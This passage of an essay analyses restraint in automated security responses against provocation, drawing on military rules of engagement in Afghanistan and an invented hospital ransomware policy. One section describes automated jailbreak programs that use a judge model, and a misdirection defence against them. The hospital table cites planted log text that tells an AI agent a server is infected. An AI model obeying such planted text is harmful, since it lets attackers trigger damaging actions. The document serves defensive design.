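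A cap on actions per hour limits the damage from a flood of false alarms. If software may isolate only five machines an hour, bait that would have disconnected 500 machines disconnects five, and people can investigate before the next hour begins. But an intruder could use up the allowance with five false alarms and then attack a sixth machine. The software should therefore alert a person when it reaches the cap, and separate caps for each department would prevent bait in one from using up the allowance for the others. During a fast, genuine outbreak, any cap will leave some infected machines connected.

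Some assets, such as a hospital's medication records, are too important for software to cut off. A list of these assets prevents a provoker from triggering the most harmful responses, but it also shows an intruder where to hide. The list should therefore rule out only disconnection, so that software can still monitor a protected server closely or block its unnecessary connections.

### Human approval for irreversible acts

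Requiring a person to approve irreversible acts gives the deployer a chance to notice bait that fooled the software, but only if that person examines the evidence independently. Ghanem cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people supervising a usually reliable system tend to stop checking it properly. This happened to both experts and novices, and training did not solve the problem. Vigilance recovered when the system's reliability varied.

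Other research that Ghanem cites found that people rely less on a machine's answer if they have to form their own judgement first. A reviewer could therefore record a decision before seeing the software's recommendation. The deployer could also slip known false alarms into the queue and measure how many the reviewer catches. If the software is wrong in 10% of cases and the reviewer never overrules it, the review is not working.

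Reviewers may also receive more requests than they have time to assess. A reviewer who needs five minutes per decision can make 96 decisions in an eight-hour shift. If the software sends 300 requests, the reviewer has about a minute and a half for each. Ghanem expects that, at high volume, reviewers would catch more errors by checking a sample of limited automatic actions than by approving each one. This is plausible, but Ghanem presents it as a hypothesis for others to test.

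Some decisions are also too urgent for anyone to review. If an attack will finish in two minutes and a competent review takes ten, a response that requires approval will come too late. In such cases, people can help more by deciding beforehand which limited actions the software may take by itself.

A provoker could adapt by overwhelming the human reviewers or misleading them. For example, a rival's lies misled the American forces who hunted the Afghan elder. Approval by a second person adds little protection if both rely on evidence the provoker supplied.

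### Different detectors and less informative replies

If two detectors have to agree before a response, bait must fool both. The benefit depends on whether the same bait tends to fool them both. Ghanem uses a formula for two stages of software development that share blind spots, and the same arithmetic applies here. Let a(x) and b(x) be the chances that a piece of bait x fools the first and second detector. If the detectors err independently on any given piece of bait, the average chance that it fools both is

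E[a(x)b(x)] = E[a(x)] × E[b(x)] + Cov(a(x), b(x)).

E is the average over all the bait, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when bait that fools one detector is more likely to fool the other.

As an invented example, suppose half of all bait is crude and never fools either of two detectors, while the other half is good and independently fools each one 80% of the time. Each detector is then fooled by 40% of all bait. Both are fooled by 32% (half of 80% × 80%), twice the 16% that multiplying 40% by 40% would give. A provoker who learned to make only good bait would fool both 64% of the time. An average over all bait can therefore make a pair of detectors look much safer than it is against someone who chooses what to send.

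Experiments with AI-written programs show both the value and the limits of diversity. In one study that Ghanem cites, a majority vote among three versions of a program reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining five versions gave less than half the improvement that independent errors would have given. These studies measured ordinary programming errors, so their figures may not apply to deliberate attacks. But they suggest that detectors from two vendors may not fail independently, since both may have learned from similar data. Pairing a learned detector with a fixed-rule tool is probably better.

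Requiring agreement also lets more real attacks go unanswered. If each detector catches 90% of real attacks and their misses are independent, both will catch only 81%. An intruder can then avoid a response by evading just one of them. A sensible compromise is to investigate when either detector raises an alarm and to act only when both do.

Another option is to give suspected attackers less useful feedback. Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, studied programs that send a model many prompts and use a second model, the judge, to recognise successful jailbreaks. A clear refusal tells the program that a prompt failed. In the worst case they analyse, every prompt would succeed unless the defence caught it. If the defence misses a share β of harmful replies and the judge never errs, the chance of at least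 one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − β)ᴺ.

If β, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a more than 99% chance in 500. Soosahabi and Namsani replace refusals with harmless replies that look cooperative. If these replies fool the attacker's judge half the time, and the attacker checks only one apparent success by hand, the chance of finding a real one stays at about 2% however many prompts the program sends. Checking ten could raise it to at most 18%.

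In tests on 50 harmful goals, the attack program GPTFuzz had ten verified successes against each of two models when the defence refused. When the defence used misdirection instead, GPTFuzz had one verified success against one model and none against the other. Both models were small and fairly old, but attackers probably depend on feedback when targeting other models too.

Misdirection is less useful against baiting because a provoker can often check the result directly, for example by seeing whether a critic's account has disappeared. Innocent users whom the defence wrongly flags would also receive misleading answers, which may be worse than a refusal because they might believe them. If a provoker planted the trigger in a shared document, misdirection could spread false answers to everyone who consulted the document. A brief, neutral reply reveals less than a detailed explanation and does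 not deceive bystanders.

### Secret thresholds and published rules

Deployers can also make rehearsal harder by keeping their rules secret, as militaries routinely do. Just Security notes that American operations orders put the rules of engagement, which govern when troops may use force, in a classified appendix.

Secrecy is harder to justify when a defence applies to the public. A right of appeal, such as the one in the Digital Services Act, is of limited use to people who don't know which rule they supposedly broke. Outsiders can't check whether a secret rule treats groups fairly, and ordinary users may break it by accident. Secrecy also protects the deployer's mistakes from criticism.

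An organisation can reasonably publish what conduct a rule covers, the penalties and how to appeal, while keeping exact thresholds and detector settings private. Ghanem also recommends hiding and regularly changing the cases used to test detectors, since an attacker who knew them could prepare for them. A person facing a penalty would still need to know which act prompted it, even if a provoker could learn something about the rule that way.

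Keeping the response rule secret can only supplement the other policies. A provoker can discover a simple threshold by experiment, and staff may leak a complicated one. A deployer could assume that its rule will become public. If a stranger could then use the rule to do a great deal of harm, the response itself needs to change.

### Restraint as doctrine in Afghanistan

On 2 July 2009, General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, tried to make restraint official policy by issuing a directive that limited air strikes and the use of artillery and other heavy weapons. ISAF's chief spokesman told the Pulitzer Center that the change reflected an understanding that the Taliban deliberately staged attacks that would lead to civilian casualties.

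*Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians* (Garamone, 2009) reports on a military directive that allowed troops to bomb homes only under very limited conditions. If Taliban fighters took cover in a house, the troops could break contact and wait for them. Commanders could still protect soldiers in direct combat. The military classified the directive but published parts of it, so both Afghan civilians and the Taliban could learn what to expect.

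The table combines figures from the Los Angeles Times' *New U.S. tactics said to reduce Afghan civilian deaths* (2009), Felter and Shapiro's *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (2017), and UNAMA, the UN mission in Afghanistan.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths from coalition action, July and August | 151 (2008) | 19 (2009) |
| Major clashes with close air support | 30–40% | About 10% |
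| Civilians killed or wounded by ISAF per combat incident | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Civilian deaths from pro-government forces, full year | About 830 (2008) | 596 (2009) |
| Civilian deaths from insurgents, full year | 1,160 (2008) | 1,630 (2009) |

ISAF evidently became less dangerous to civilians, although the directive may not be the only reason. The casualty rate per incident began to fall in late May, when ISAF's leadership started to emphasise the problem, more than a month before the directive. The figures for 2009 as a whole also include six months under the old rules.

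UNAMA recorded 14% more civilian deaths overall in 2009 than in 2008. Pro-government forces killed about 230 fewer civilians, but insurgents killed about 470 more. Felter and Shapiro think the limits on firepower also protected the Taliban, which probably contributed to the increase.

Whether restraint reduced insurgent attacks is less certain. Time's *McChrystal's Rules Helped Reduce Attacks, Study Says* (2010) refers to research by Condra and colleagues, who measured what happened after civilian casualties but did not test the rules themselves. The size of the effect they found is also uncertain, because the revised paper gives one extra violent incident per case of civilian harm in its summary but six in its main text. An internal ISAF study in 2010 found that attacks on coalition forces stayed higher for 14 weeks after ISAF killed civilians.

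Part of the benefit may have been more information from civilians. Felter and Shapiro report that in Iraq, a typical incident in which the coalition harmed civilians led to about 1.6 fewer tips from the public the following week. They also describe a failed attempt at baiting. In January 2010 the Taliban spread a rumour in Garmsir district that American troops had defaced a Koran. An angry crowd threw rocks and bricks at a unit of Marines and seriously injured several. The Marines did not use more force, though the rules allowed it, and the crowd left after learning that the rumour was false. In the following months, local people helped the unit find an unusually large number of roadside bombs. The Marines may already have had better relations with residents than other units did, so the case is only suggestive.

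Soldiers bore some of the risk. In one raid, Army Rangers came under fire from a thick-walled building, and one was seriously wounded. Their own weapons could not stop the shooting, but their superiors refused a request for a helicopter missile and ordered them to withdraw. The Washington Times (2013) quoted a retired intelligence officer who blamed the new rules for casualties more than doubling between January 2009 and August 2010. However, thousands of additional troops were fighting their way into Taliban strongholds in the same period, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the rules caused the increase.

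Kolenda found that the rate of American deaths in ground fighting was 7% lower in 2012 than in 2006, before the first such directive. This comparison leaves out the increase in between, and Kolenda had advised the commanders responsible for the policy. The comparison is still evidence against a lasting rise in deaths, but the available figures can't rule out that some soldiers died because of the rules.

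McChrystal's successor, General David Petraeus, found that some officers had added their own restrictions. DVIDS's *ISAF Commander Issues Updated Tactical Directive* reports that the August 2010 directive prohibited this without his approval. Kolenda reports that civilian deaths from international forces fell by 41% between 2010 and 2012, while American deaths in ground fighting fell by 22% per deployed soldier. The extra restrictions were apparently not needed to protect civilians, although the war was also changing in other ways.

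The Diplomat's *With Relaxed Restrictions, More Civilians Died in Air Strikes in Afghanistan* (2020) reports that the number of civilians killed by international air strikes rose by about 330% between 2016 and 2019, after the Trump administration relaxed the rules for air strikes in 2017. This is a count of deaths, so it does not separate the effect of looser rules from that of additional bombing.

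American policy has since moved further from restraint. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) accuses the Defense Department of abolishing teams that worked to limit civilian harm. Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026), in *From Promise to Peril*, link this change to more civilian casualties, including more than 150 deaths in American strikes on a school in Iran.

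### When restraint invites more attacks

The main objection to restraint is that it encourages attackers to wear the defender down. Kydd and Walter raise this risk themselves. Soldiers in Afghanistan complained that the limits on firepower had emboldened the Taliban. A British sergeant in Helmand agreed that troops had killed too many civilians, but said the troops could not shoot back when people shot at them.

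An invented example shows when the objection succeeds. Suppose a broad response would do 20 units of harm to bystanders and end the attacks for good. A narrow response would do 2 units of harm, but the attacks would continue and each would do 1 more unit. The narrow response does less harm overall if fewer than 18 further attacks follow, and more if over 18 do. If the broad response creates new attackers, as bombing did in Vietnam, it fails to end the attacks and the calculation changes.

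Restraint is the better policy when the attack does little damage by itself and the response would do much more, as is usually true of a fake trigger. It is also better when the defender needs bystanders' cooperation, as ISAF needed tips about bombs. Critics of restraint are right when each attack does real damage, the attacker can keep going and the restrained response does nothing to stop it. Their objection is also stronger when the defender faces an isolated group, as Lyall's results from Chechnya suggest.

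Restraint works better if the defender has a precise alternative. Kolenda writes that after Afghan forces took over the fighting in 2013, they lacked ISAF's more precise weapons, gun battles became longer and more frequent, and more civilians died in the crossfire. The Rangers at the thick-walled building had a similar problem because they could only fire a missile or withdraw.

The risk that an attacker will wear down an automated defence is an argument for responding more strongly as damage accumulates. Counting actual damage is safer than counting alarms, because wearing a system down requires some damage, while fake bait may cause none. A provoker willing to carry out real attacks could still trigger stronger responses, so these should be aimed more closely at the attacker, not simply disconnect more people.

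### A policy for a hospital network

This invented example shows how these measures could work together. At two in the morning, a hospital's detector reports that a computer on a surgical ward is rapidly renaming files on a shared drive, which may mean ransomware. The hospital has already listed the systems that software must never disconnect, including medication records and intensive-care monitors, and has rehearsed working on paper.

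1. With only one alarm, the software saves a copy of the shared drive and records more detail about the ward computer's activity. It disconnects nothing.
2. Within a minute, it checks the ward computer's own records to confirm that this machine is renaming the files. It also checks for changes to decoy files, which no employee has a reason to open. If neither check supports the alarm, a person reviews it in the morning.
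3. If both checks support it, the software blocks that computer's access to the shared drive for 15 minutes. Nurses can still open medication records on it. An extension requires a new kind of evidence.
4. The software may block one computer per ward and four across the hospital in any hour. After that, it calls the on-call security engineer, and the existing blocks stay in place until they expire.
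5. If the intruder seems to have reached the medication server, the software may cut that server's internet connections, which the wards do not need. It leaves the server's connections to the wards alone and calls both the engineer and the senior clinician on duty.
6. The engineer and the clinician each record a judgement before seeing the software's recommendation. They can isolate the server only if both agree and the wards have switched to paper. They reconsider the decision every 30 minutes.

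The table shows how this policy would handle four kinds of bait.

| Bait | Where it fails | What the provoker still achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Forged traffic that seems to come from the ward computer | The computer's own records do not match | An alarm for someone to review |
| Text in a log telling an AI agent that the medication server is infected | No independent evidence supports it | A few minutes of an analyst's time |
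| Real file renaming, including decoys, on one ward computer | The block is narrow and expires | 15 minutes without the shared drive on one computer |
| The same on 20 ward computers | The software stops after four blocks | Four short blocks and an interrupted night for the engineer |

The policy is slower than one that isolates everything at the first alarm. If real ransomware encrypts the medication server in 5 minutes and the two approvers need 15, they will be too late to save it, and staff would then depend on backups and paper procedures. The hospital accepts this risk because wrongly disconnecting the server could also harm patients.

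An intruder could also trigger four blocks as a distraction and then attack a fifth computer, which the engineer would have to deal with by hand. The hardest case is an intruder who really controls the medication server and encrypts a few records so that the hospital will disconnect it. The evidence would be genuine, and the engineer and clinician might be right to isolate the server even if they suspected a provocation. The harm to patients would depend on how well the wards could work on paper and how quickly the hospital could restore the server.
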